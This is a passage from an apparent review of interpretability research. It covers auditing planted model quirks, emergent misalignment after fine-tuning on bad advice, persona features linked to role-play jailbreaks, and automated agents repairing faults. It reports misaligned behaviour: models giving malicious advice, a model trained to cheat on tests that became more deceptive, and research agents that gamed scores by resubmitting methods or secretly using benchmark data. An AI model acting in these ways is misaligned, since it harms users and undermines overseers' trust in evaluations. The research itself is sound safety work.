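0 ≤ Acc(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(*I* / 2)

Here *D* is the ten answers, *V* is the model's explanation and *W* is the tool's output. Acc is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with that information, and *I* measures how much the tool's output reveals about the next answer beyond what the question, the ten answers and the explanation already reveal. If *I* is zero, the tool cannot help, however accurately it describes the network. The zero on the left means that extra information can't lower an ideal investigator's accuracy, though a real investigator may misread it.

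The table shows the percentage of new answers predicted correctly. The 90% intervals are about 2 points either way.

| What the investigator saw | No trained explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Ten answers and the model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Ten answers and gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Ten answers and relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
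| Ten answers and SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Ten answers and the logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Ten answers and circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking for explanations worked at least as well as any tool when the explanations were true. When they were false or absent, only the two gradient-based methods helped. Plain gradients score each item's influence on the answer, much as in the Alzheimer's study. Relevance patching did slightly better. Circuit tracing, which tries to map the network's steps from input to output, gave no reliable benefit.

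The gradient methods' advantage may come partly from the investigator making poor use of the ten answers. A simple program used only those answers to find decision trees that fitted them, then took a majority vote among the trees. It scored 78.5% on the models with false explanations, almost the same as relevance patching. But the program was designed for rules that are decision trees, and a developer would not know the form of a real fault in advance.

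Relevance patching helped more with identifying which items a model used than with predicting its answers. Among the models with no trained explanation, it raised the score for naming the right items from 61.6% to 78.4%, but the investigator often still got the cut-offs wrong, such as whether the risk had to be above 70 or 80. A developer who mainly wants to know what a model relies on may therefore gain more from it than the accuracy figures suggest. Investigators who read the false explanations named the irrelevant items from them more often than chance, while those using gradient-based tools did not name these items significantly more often than chance.

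To find out why the other tools failed, Zhong and colleagues examined what determined the score each tool gave an item. Whether the item was part of the rule explained an additional 56% of the variation in scores for relevance patching, but only 2% for the logit lens. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which item it was, so they reflected the network's input rather than the information that determined its output. Probes have the same weakness.

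An AI research agent then spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the investigator and gained only 1 or 2 points over relevance patching. These were small models with short rules and clearly labelled inputs, so finding a real fault is likely to be harder.

### How the planting affects the result

A tool's success at finding planted behaviours may depend on traces left by the planting. Szablewski and colleagues tested this by planting the same behaviour in different ways. Their three harmless quirks were believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food and bringing up submarines in military discussions. Using two small language models and seven training methods, they produced 61 models. They adjusted the training so that nearly all the models with a given quirk showed it about equally often in relevant conversations. Otherwise, a tool might do better on one model because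 that model's quirk was stronger.

The tools still gave very different results depending on how the model had learned the quirk. An investigator using activation oracles found the quirk in 41.1% of tests on average when the researchers had trained it directly into the model, but in 16.3% when the model had learned it from the answers of another model that had it. The quirk was also usually harder to find when the researchers worked it into a stage of the model's normal training, which is probably closer to how real faults arise. The ranking of the other training methods varied from one quirk to another and sometimes between the two language models.

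These differences don't seem to be due to chance, because repeating the training with the data in a different order gave similar scores for the cake quirk. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct training on unnatural text leaves traces in the model that make the quirk easier to find. That casts doubt on the one clear gain from using model internals in AuditBench, which came from models trained on invented documents.

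Most of the better results also required a copy of the model from before the researchers added the quirk. A developer may have an earlier version of a real model, but it will usually differ from the current one in many ways besides the fault. The study covers only three quirks in models with about a billion parameters, and larger models might give different results. Its recommendation to test each tool on behaviours planted at equal strength in several ways is sensible for models of any size.

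*How to train your model organism* (2026) also found that the benefit of access to a model's internals depends on the fault. It planted biases in clinical language models and asked an AI investigator to identify them. Access to internals helped when the bias concerned patients' race, but steering lowered the investigator's success by 0.21 when the bias concerned age. Questioning alone worked best on the models that mentioned their bias most often (a correlation of 0.79), so developers most need another tool for biases that a model seldom mentions.

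### Predicting what an edit will change

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, look for odd behaviour that occurs naturally instead of planting it. They change the prompt to see what causes the behaviour, and score a tool by whether it helps predict the effect of the change.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. For `randomNum(10, 2)`, the first two steps give a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma said the result lay between 2 and 9. It misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses.

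The names may have misled Gemma, since a value called `max` sounds like an upper limit. If so, renaming the two values `a` and `b` should remove most of the errors, whereas the error rate should stay near 87% if Gemma can't follow the arithmetic. After the renaming, the error rate fell to about 3% (1 of 30 responses).

To score a tool, the researchers turn the edit into a claim, such as "renaming the values would change the error rate by at least 30 points". A predictor, itself a language model, reads the original conversation and the claim and estimates the probability that the claim is true, first without the tool and then with it. True claims come from edits that changed the behaviour by at least 50 points, and false ones from edits that changed it by at most 15. The false claims are plausible because an AI investigator had judged each of those edits worth trying.

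The table gives the AUROC for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The third tool, a natural-language autoencoder, writes a description of the network's activations at a chosen word.

| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With an SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |
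| With a natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions significantly worse. Results were similar for a second target model, Qwen3-8B. Karvonen also led the work that introduced activation oracles, so hostility to the tools is unlikely to explain these results.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Among 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated the cause for only three. In one case, the descriptions misled the predictor. Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch, but the user had not named a channel, and Gemma filled in "xqc", copied from an unrelated tool's default setting. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor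 wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. It had got this right without the descriptions.

The tools may do better on planted behaviours than on natural ones because a planted behaviour can put something into the activations that is absent from the conversation. An investigator looking for a secret word, for example, can search for a concept that nobody has mentioned. The cause of a natural behaviour is often already in the prompt, and the investigator has to work out which of many ordinary details matters.

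Some researchers value these tools mainly as a source of hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a strange behaviour, such as answering an English question in Russian. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models, which named the published cause within three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so they may have unintentionally included hints. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that choosing between hypotheses matters more than producing them, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues found that producing the right one was the hard part. But in Sheshadri's AuditBench, the investigator first had to discover that something was wrong, while Karvonen's models were told the odd behaviour and only had to work out its cause.

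Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. The trained models predicted about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, but a different model trained on the same data did equally well. The results therefore gave no evidence that the models had information about themselves that another model couldn't learn from the same examples.

A developer who can edit the prompt doesn't need to predict the result of an edit, since a full investigation with 10 to 15 edits costs about $2 in fees for the investigating model. Reading a network's internals would be more valuable when no simple edit can settle the question, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test without saying so. Karvonen and colleagues regard failure on the easier cases as a bad sign for these harder ones. But they kept only behaviours whose causes they could isolate by editing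 the prompt, so a predictor could often find the cause by reading the conversation. Their test is weaker evidence about causes that don't show up in the conversation.

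## Tracing and repairing harmful behaviour after fine-tuning

To remove a fault found in a language model, a developer needs a cause she can change, evidence that changing it removes the fault, and a check that the change hasn't broken anything else. Researchers at OpenAI did much of this for a fault that begins in a narrow set of training examples and spreads to the model's general behaviour.

Betley and colleagues discovered that GPT-4o began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code after they fine-tuned it on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. They called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same result by training on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad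 car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct answers did not become misaligned.

The researchers measured the fault by asking the model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another language model graded the answers. The misalignment score is the percentage of answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

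### From two million features to ten

The car advice didn't tell anyone to rob a bank, so the training data alone doesn't explain the answer. Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the model's activations, using an SAE with 2.1 million features. They had trained the SAE on the base model, which is GPT-4o before developers train it to act as an assistant.

The researchers ran the 44 questions through the original model and the fine-tuned ones and calculated how much each feature's average activation had increased. They averaged this increase over nine misaligned models, ranked the features by the result, and kept the top 1,000.

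A feature can become more active without causing the fault, so the next step was to steer the original model with each of the 1,000. Steering changes the activations *a* at every word to

*a*′ = *a* + *s* *d*

where *d* is the feature's direction and *s* is the strength, which can be negative. The researchers took the 40 features that produced the most misalignment and adjusted the strength for each, so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent. They then concentrated on the ten with the strongest effect.

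The feature that ranked tenth in the original list was the most powerful. The researchers interpreted it by reading the texts that activate it most, which are mostly quotations from morally dubious characters, such as a German wartime pilot joking about firing on a crowd. In chat data, the feature responds to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules), especially those that tell the model to play a character with no rules. It separates these role-play jailbreaks from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.96. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

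This suggests an explanation for the spread. The base model learned to imitate many kinds of character from its training text. A villain or a joker might write bad car advice, so fine-tuning on such advice makes the model imitate those characters more, including their other habits. Some reasoning models that the team had rewarded for wrong answers referred to a "bad boy persona" in the text they wrote before answering.

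### Steering as a test of cause

Steering can test this explanation in both directions. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it made the misaligned models give fewer. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), subtracting it almost completely suppressed the misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on wrong legal information. This direction is therefore an important part of the cause but probably not all of it.

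Adding the feature to a healthy model shows what the feature can cause, but something else might have gone wrong in the faulty model. Subtracting the feature tests the faulty model directly, though steering it away from villainous language might reduce malicious answers whatever their cause.

Wang and colleagues helped to close this gap with another experiment. They steered the original model with the toxic persona feature, and this alone made the wrong answers in every bad-advice dataset more probable and nearly all the sets of correct answers less probable. Because fine-tuning makes the answers in the training data more probable, training on the bad data would tend to strengthen the feature, as the explanation requires.

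Steering is less suitable as a permanent repair. OpenAI calls it a "blunt instrument" because steering strongly enough to produce misalignment sometimes also makes answers incoherent or cuts them short. These side effects are tolerable in an experiment but would make a model hard to sell.

OpenAI's later *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the features whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. It links several of them to helpful-assistant characters and reports that they help cause good behaviour. A separate project, *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025), found features that became more active in misaligned versions of Llama and Qwen, so the approach also works on models other than GPT-4o.

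### How early the warning comes

Wang and colleagues trained models on synthetic code and advice, and the change in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. The feature also became more active in some models that passed the 44-question test. In datasets of 6,000 examples that mixed good and bad, the feature was substantially more active when 5% of the examples were bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

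Each mixture produced a separate model, so the warning was early in that it took less bad data to trigger, not in that it came sooner in a single training run. The model with 5% bad data might never have caused trouble. The score on a direct test for insecure code also rose before the broader misalignment score did, so a developer who thought to run that test could have been warned without an SAE.

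The feature gave a more useful warning about a version of GPT-4o that the team had fine-tuned to cheat on programming tests. The model scored zero on the 44 questions, but the feature was more active than in a comparison model, and other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive. Some other models, fine-tuned on human-written answers, gave garbled and occasionally malicious replies, but the feature was not very active in them. The researchers think this is a separate fault, which is plausible, but a developer relying on this feature alone would have had no warning.

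A developer also has to find the right feature before she can monitor it. Wang and colleagues had first ranked features using questions that already exposed the fault, so they repeated the ranking using only examples from the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature came 58th, and three sarcasm features came 45th, 47th and 73rd. A developer who read the top 100 would have found all four, but she would still have needed a measure of bad behaviour to learn by steering which of the 100 mattered.

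### A repair with 120 examples

The researchers repaired a model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning it again on good examples. About 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to nearly zero. Correct health advice worked almost as well, reducing the score to 0.5% after 35 training steps of four examples each.

Retraining on health advice repaired the model less completely than that score suggests. The resulting model was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, and its toxic persona feature remained above the original level. On a broader set of tests, all the harmful behaviours became less common during retraining on secure code, but some had not returned to normal after 180 steps, which a developer who stopped at the first good score would have missed.

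The retraining didn't require the SAE, because the researchers chose the 120 examples without using features. A developer who knew nothing about persona features could have tried the same thing, or gone back to the model saved before fine-tuning and left out the insecure code. The researchers had added the bad data themselves, so they knew the cause from the start. Their diagnosis explained how it had such a wide effect.

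The diagnosis helps explain why health advice could repair a model trained on bad code. If the fault is a character the model has adopted, any examples of a helpful character might weaken it, whereas the repair would be odd if the fault were a collection of separate bad habits. The feature can also serve as a second check on a repair, since it was still elevated in the model that had kept more of its tendency to write insecure code. However, the direct test for insecure code also revealed that tendency.

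Even the diagnosis may not have needed an SAE. Wang and colleagues describe concurrent work by Soligo and colleagues, who averaged a model's activations separately over misaligned and aligned answers and took the difference between the two averages. Steering with this direction also caused misalignment in an aligned model, and removing it reduced misalignment in several misaligned ones. Wang and colleagues say that SAEs let them progress faster than such simpler methods. They also acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case, because the fault was known and conspicuous and only a short, narrow period of training separated the two models they compared.

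### Which features contributed to an answer

A developer may not have a healthy version of the model for comparison, and the features that changed most may not be the ones that matter. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, address both problems by comparing a good and a bad answer from the same model to the same prompt. For each answer they estimate a feature's contribution with a version of the gradient attribution that Goodfire used on the Alzheimer's classifier:

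attribution = −(*g* · *d*) × ((*a* − *ā*) · *d*)

Here *a* is the vector of activations at a word of the prompt, *ā* is its average over many prompts, *d* is the feature's direction, and *g* is the gradient of the loss. The loss falls as the answer becomes more probable, so a feature gets a high score if it is unusually active and makes that answer more probable. The researchers average each feature's scores over the prompt, then subtract its average for the good answer from its average for the bad one.

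Suppose a prompt about medicines activates a "medicine" feature 2 units above average, and each unit adds 0.3 to the log probability of both the harmful and the harmless answer. The feature therefore adds 0.6 to each, and the difference is zero. Another feature is only 1 unit above average, but it adds 0.4 to the log probability of the harmful answer and subtracts 0.1 from that of the harmless one. Its difference is 0.5, so it ranks higher although it is less active.

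Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried this on a model trained to give inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of answers, and on a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't, using 148 pairs. In both cases, the top 100 features by attribution included more that could steer the behaviour than the top 100 by change in activation, and had a larger average effect.

Steering with the same feature increased both faults more than steering with any other feature the researchers tested, raising misalignment by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%. The feature responds to heated political argument, and the researchers call it "provocative". The two faults may therefore share part of their mechanism, in which case a repair for one might reduce the other, but the researchers did not retrain either model to test this. Steering with this feature might also push a model towards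 many kinds of extreme answer, although its high attribution in both cases suggests that it contributed to the original faults.

### A real fault traced to its training data

Diagnosis is more valuable when nobody knows which data caused the problem. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report that accompanied the model, describes using SAE features and other interpretability methods to investigate the model's behaviour. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) gives a fuller account of one such investigation, in which early training versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language.

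The team used a natural-language autoencoder instead of an SAE. One language model describes an activation in words, a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. In one conversation, the user mentioned vodka and the model answered in Russian. But the descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the model's answer well before the model gave it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

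This made the researchers suspect that someone had translated foreign prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for signs of the user's "real" language. The researchers searched the data and found such pairs.

The search gave the researchers a cause they could change, but the paper does not report training a version without the faulty examples to see whether the language switching disappears. The tool may also have been unnecessary, since older Claude models could often guess the cause of this problem in Karvonen's test. In another case from the paper, the model kept writing 48 as the answer to a problem although its own working gave 24. Researchers suspected that it had memorised a wrong answer from its training data before they used the autoencoder.

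### Repair by trial and error

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported an approach that doesn't depend on finding the cause of a fault. Five AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each of ten faults for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and trained a small language model with it for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result, and the agents used the scores to choose what to try next.

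Every method combined a training objective with data that the agent built or collected. The agents could use any intervention during training, including ones that used the model's internals, but the system selected methods by their scores, not by whether they explained the fault. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier agent that also used fine-tuning to reduce faults such as political bias and giving in to users who are wrong.

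For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the training had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

For each fault, they took the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, while one that closed 60% on all three would score 60%. The table shows the best method for each fault.

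| Fault | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Exploiting a flawed measure of success | 96% |
| Stating something the model knows is false | 82% |
| Following instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Complying with jailbreaks | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Revealing private information | 57% |
| Seeking power | 41% |
| Making claims a source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
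| Giving in to a user's false belief | 26% |

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are somewhat too high, because each is the best of roughly 150 noisy results. But for all ten faults, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to larger models. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the result did not generalise. Starting them with an experienced researcher's idea made no difference to their results.

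The study also rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores on tests of general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. Methods that caused small losses could still pass, and these tests would not show whether a model trained to resist jailbreaks had begun to refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous. The researchers excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs because the agents had cheated, in ways such as resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score or secretly using benchmark data.

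In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 used this approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples brought that version close to the released model's scores on the ten faults. Repair by trial and error can therefore work on large models as well as small ones, at least for faults that people can already measure.

Ten benchmarks for well-known faults would not have revealed that Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in Russian. Once people had noticed the problem, an agent could probably have trained it away, since a program can easily check which language an answer is in. But the mismatched translations would still have been in the training data and could have caused the same fault in the next model trained on them.

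## How the requirements differ, and which methods meet them

The table has a row for each purpose instead of each profession, because one person can want different things from a model at different times.

| Purpose and cases | User's question | What is explained | Vocabulary | Time | Cost of a wrong explanation | Test that settles it | What worked and what failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
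| Learn a new idea (chess) | What does the model know that I don't? | The whole model | Example positions, because the ideas have no names | Hours | Wasted study | Solving new problems without the model | Puzzles chosen using concept directions: scores rose, but there was no control group |
| Choose what to test (antibiotics, Alzheimer's) | Which lead deserves an experiment? | The world | Chemical groups, lengths of DNA | Days to years | A wasted experiment | The experiment | Rationale search: led to a compound that worked in mice. SAE attribution: promising in 25 people |
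| Learn a mechanism (planets, cells) | What rule produced the data? | The world | Equations, genes that control other genes | Years | A false theory | Predicting the result of an intervention | Formulas fitted to predictions, attention weights and SAEs: failed. Probes: partial success on a network limited to two positions |
| Decide about one patient (heat maps, written explanations) | Should I act on this prediction? | One prediction | Symptoms, findings, diagnoses | Minutes | The wrong treatment | Accuracy when the model is right and when it is wrong, counted separately | Heat maps: no clear protection against wrong predictions. Written explanations: helped people accept right answers, not reject wrong ones |
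| Find a fault (pneumonia, COVID-19 X-rays, hidden objectives) | Has the model learned something it shouldn't have? | The whole model | Input variables, image details, behaviours | Days or weeks | A harmful model in use | Changing the input or data and running the model again; for the pneumonia model, a trial | Readable curves, edited images and varied questioning: worked. Heat maps and SAEs: unreliable |
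| Repair a fault (fine-tuned models) | What change would remove it? | The whole model | Training examples, SAE features | Hours or days | The fault remains, or a new one appears | Retraining, then testing for the fault and for side effects | Retraining on good examples: worked. Steering: confirmed a cause, but made a poor permanent repair |

### What happens to a wrong explanation

The rows differ most in what a wrong explanation leads to. A chemist who gets a false lead from a network tests it and moves on. Suppose a fraction *p* of her leads are true, testing one costs *c*, and a true one is worth *v*. Testing pays on average if

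*p* > *c* / *v*

If a new antibiotic is worth 1,000 times as much as a growth test, she gains as long as more than one lead in 1,000 is true. A clinician usually has to act on an explanation without testing it. If acting on a sound one does a patient an amount of good *b*, and acting on a misleading one does an amount of harm *h*, she does more good than harm only if

*p* > *h* / (*b* + *h*)

If acting on an unsound explanation does as much harm as acting on a sound one does good, more than half of the explanations must be sound. If it does four times as much harm, more than 80% must be. A method that gives one good explanation in ten could therefore be dangerous in a clinic, even if it would be excellent in a chemistry laboratory.

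The chemist's advantage depends on how good her test is. Suppose 10 of 1,000 leads are true and the test wrongly passes 5% of the false ones. About 50 false leads will pass, along with at most 10 true ones, so most of the apparent discoveries will be wrong. A second, independent test would cut the 50 to two or three. Antibiotic researchers can run a second test, but researchers looking for a blood marker need a better list of leads to start with, because each of their tests is slow.

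A clinician can do some filtering if the explanation includes something she can check on the spot, such as a quotation or a finding on a scan. With the heat maps in the hospital trial, clinicians could check little except whether the colour was in a sensible place.

A developer can usually rule out a false lead quickly by changing the input or the training data and running the model again. But rerunning a model at a company can be slow. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 people who build or manage machine-learning systems at 20 companies. A data engineer at a bank told them that rerunning two years of transactions could take several days. Another interviewee often couldn't tell whether a fault came from the model or from the software around it.

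Missed leads, however, are more serious for developers than for chemists, because overlooking a fault may lead to the release of a harmful model, while overlooking a useful substructure means a lost opportunity. Developers therefore have more reason to use several methods that fail in different ways, even if each produces some false alarms.

### The same method in different hands

Heat maps helped the researchers who traced the COVID-19 shortcuts but did little for the clinicians in the hospital trial, although both groups got the same kind of information, a location in an image. The maps were more useful to the researchers because only they could edit the X-rays to test the suspicions the maps raised.

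SAEs have a similarly mixed record. They helped OpenAI's researchers explain how bad advice made a model malicious, because the researchers had an unaffected version for comparison and could test each candidate feature by steering. They did not help Karvonen's predictors determine how editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. In the cell models, they found hardly any gene regulation, probably because the models had learned so little of it. If so, a better SAE would not help.

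A feature's meaning can also change with the data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that used conversations to find a feature that seemed to control whether a language model refuses a request. That interpretation did not hold on ordinary web text. A developer who relied on the feature would need to check it on every kind of text users send, while a scientist using an SAE to generate ideas could discard it.

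These results are evidence against ranking methods on a single scale. They also suggest that a method's success depends heavily on what its user can compare and change. For example, a hospital safety team with a thousand heat maps, the patients' records and permission to rerun the model might learn a lot from maps that are nearly useless at the bedside.

### What people say they need

Liao, Zhang and colleagues asked 35 specialists in explainable AI which qualities of an explanation matter for which use (*Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, 2022). Each specialist considered one of five applications, such as medical diagnosis or loan approval, and rated 12 qualities from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important) for up to six uses. The table shows some of the average ratings.

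| Quality of the explanation | Improving a model | Supporting a decision | Learning about a subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the model | 4.61 | 4.14 | 4.20 |
| Stable across similar cases | 4.27 | 3.83 | 4.17 |
| Shows how certain the model is | 4.24 | 4.26 | 3.83 |
| Open about its own limits | 4.06 | 4.11 | 4.23 |
| Complete | 3.67 | 3.11 | 4.00 |
| Answers follow-up questions | 3.33 | 4.29 | 3.86 |
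| Suggests what to do next | 3.48 | 3.91 | 3.29 |
| Tells the user something new | 2.88 | 3.20 | 3.17 |

The specialists cared most about faithfulness when improving a model, which fits the developer's need to find the real cause. When making decisions, they accepted less stability and completeness if they could ask follow-up questions and get advice on what to do. One said that completeness matters for understanding a whole system, while someone making a decision needs to know when to be extra careful.

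The relative importance of the qualities varied significantly between uses (p = 0.038) but not between applications, which supports grouping the cases by purpose. However, only about seven specialists considered each application, so the survey could easily have missed differences between, say, medicine and lending.

Liao and colleagues also surveyed 32 people with some investing experience, using an investment adviser as the example. The investors largely agreed with the specialists, but cared much more about explanations tailored to them (3.88 against 3.14 on average). The specialists wanted to be able to question the system, while Liao and colleagues suspect that the investors would rather get the right explanation without having to ask.

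The survey measures opinions, some of which don't match what happens when people use explanations. Both groups rated showing the model's certainty highly, but in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, displaying an AI's confidence made no significant difference to how well people performed with the AI. The survey's 12 qualities also leave out whether an explanation lets the user verify the answer, which Fok and Weld consider the main condition for helping with a decision.

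The ratings for novelty were probably low because none of the five applications involved research, whereas the whole purpose of the chess study was to find something new. Someone who uses a loan model to learn about lending wants reliable patterns and may not care whether an expert already knows them.

Hong and colleagues' interviewees described more specific needs. One data scientist had learned from a doctor that doctors always look at five things. A list of 200 variables was useless to such a doctor, and so was a list of the top ten if she could not act on any of them. A consultant found that the most important variables tend to be banal, with the interesting ones starting around fifth or sixth place. If both are right, a list short enough to suit a doctor will often leave out the variables an analyst wants.

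Stability, which the specialists rated highly for improving a model, was a practical problem for these interviewees. One tried LIME, a method that explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to similar inputs, and got very different results on each run. SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input variables, gave him consistent results. But a method can be consistently wrong, and he did not think consistency was enough to make SHAP trustworthy.

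For another team, the most useful explanation was a guarantee. Its engineers constrained a model so that a higher grade average or law-school test score could never lower an applicant's rating. Users could understand this rule without seeing how the model worked, and it covered every prediction. Such guarantees suit relationships people are sure about. A rule that asthma must never lower the predicted risk of death would have removed the worst fault in the pneumonia model, but somebody would have had to think of imposing it.

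The interviewees also used explanations to win over colleagues, auditors and customers. Several said that persuading others to trust a model often came first. This can reward explanations for being convincing, and convincing explanations can mislead people, as the written explanations of moles did. Most of the interviewees were data scientists the researchers found through acquaintances, so their accounts of doctors and bank staff are mostly second-hand.

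### Why a job title is a poor guide

Hong and colleagues sort people into those who build models, those who look for problems in them, and those who use the results. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) objects that such categories mix up what people know with what they want. A doctor and a patient both use a diagnostic model's output, but they need different explanations because they know different things.

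Their framework describes knowledge and needs separately. Knowledge can be formal (textbook theory), instrumental (skill with tools) or personal (lived experience), and it can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider society in which people use the model. Needs range from long-term goals, such as understanding the model, down to particular tasks, such as judging whether one prediction is reliable.

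The separation matters most for debugging. Suresh and colleagues found that earlier work usually treats debugging as a job for machine-learning experts, although people affected by a model may be the first to notice its errors. The cases in the table support this view. Medical knowledge exposed the problem with the asthma term, and two dermatologists found that skin classifiers responded to the tint of a photograph. Neither discovery required knowledge of how the model was trained, but the developers first had to present its behaviour in terms that doctors could judge.

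Suresh and colleagues coded 58 papers on interpretability and its users to see which needs researchers address. Twenty-one discussed debugging or improving a model, and 21 discussed justifying an action based on its output. Only ten discussed learning about a subject, seven contesting a decision, and six finding out how a system uses one's data. The counts measure what researchers write about, which may differ from what people need. But they suggest that the field has done little to help patients who want to contest an automated decision, which European data protection law already allows in some cases.

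Although persuasion came up in some of the 58 papers, Suresh and colleagues left it out of their framework because companies want it from users, who don't seek it for themselves. This distinction is useful when reading the interviews, because an explanation that an engineer says builds trust may not help the users.

Suresh and colleagues also suggest that medical students might stand in when a study can't recruit enough doctors, because they share the doctors' formal knowledge. The dermatology experiment makes this look risky, since the students there appeared more likely than practising physicians to depend on the AI's answer. Some of that difference came from how the researchers defined dependence. Even so, students have less clinical experience, which might be what lets a doctor resist bad advice.

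### One definition or many uses

If purposes differ this much, "interpretability" may not refer to a single property. Zachary Lipton argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that people use the word for several different aims. Discussing his essay, Hong and colleagues point out that "trust", for example, may mean confidence that a model is accurate or a detailed understanding of how it works. Thorough testing could justify confidence in a black box's accuracy without showing how it works.

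Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim responded to the same confusion in 2017 by proposing a way to test explanations. They treated interpretability as a stand-in for other aims that are hard to measure directly, such as safety and fairness, and described three levels of evaluation. The most demanding has experts do their real task. A less demanding one gives other people a simplified task, and the least demanding involves no people, only a formal measure that is supposed to reflect what people need.

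Suresh and colleagues found that researchers most often use the kind of test that requires the fewest resources, and least often the kind that requires the most. The less demanding tests can mislead. Liao and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Buçinca and others, which found that people's success at guessing a model's output from an explanation did not predict how well the explanation would help them with an actual decision. To guess the output, people have to study an explanation that they could ignore when making a decision.

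Other researchers want a definition of explanation that doesn't depend on the user. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose one for mechanistic interpretability, the part of the field that studies how a network's internal components produce its outputs. They require an explanation to concern the model itself, refer to things that exist in it, trace a causal mechanism, and be open to refutation. They argue that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract, so it makes sense to ask how well an explanation fits a network, regardless of who reads it.

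Faithfulness probably doesn't depend on the reader. An account of what a network computes is correct or incorrect whether or not a clinician finds it useful. But the definition isn't enough to choose a method. For example, the antibiotic rationales might not meet it, and chemists still found them useful.

If methods are judged only by their uses, each new use may need its own trial, because success in one setting doesn't guarantee success in another. Liao and colleagues suggest a shortcut in which a researcher scores a method on each quality, weights the scores by how much each quality matters for the intended use, and adds them up.

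The weights may change little, as an example with invented scores shows. Suppose one method retrieves similar cases, another gives a full formula, and the specialists' ratings serve as the weights.

| | Similar cases | Full formula |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Completeness | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Shows certainty | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Easy to understand | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| **Weighted total for improving a model** | **8.95** | **9.60** |
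| **Weighted total for supporting a decision** | **8.75** | **8.72** |

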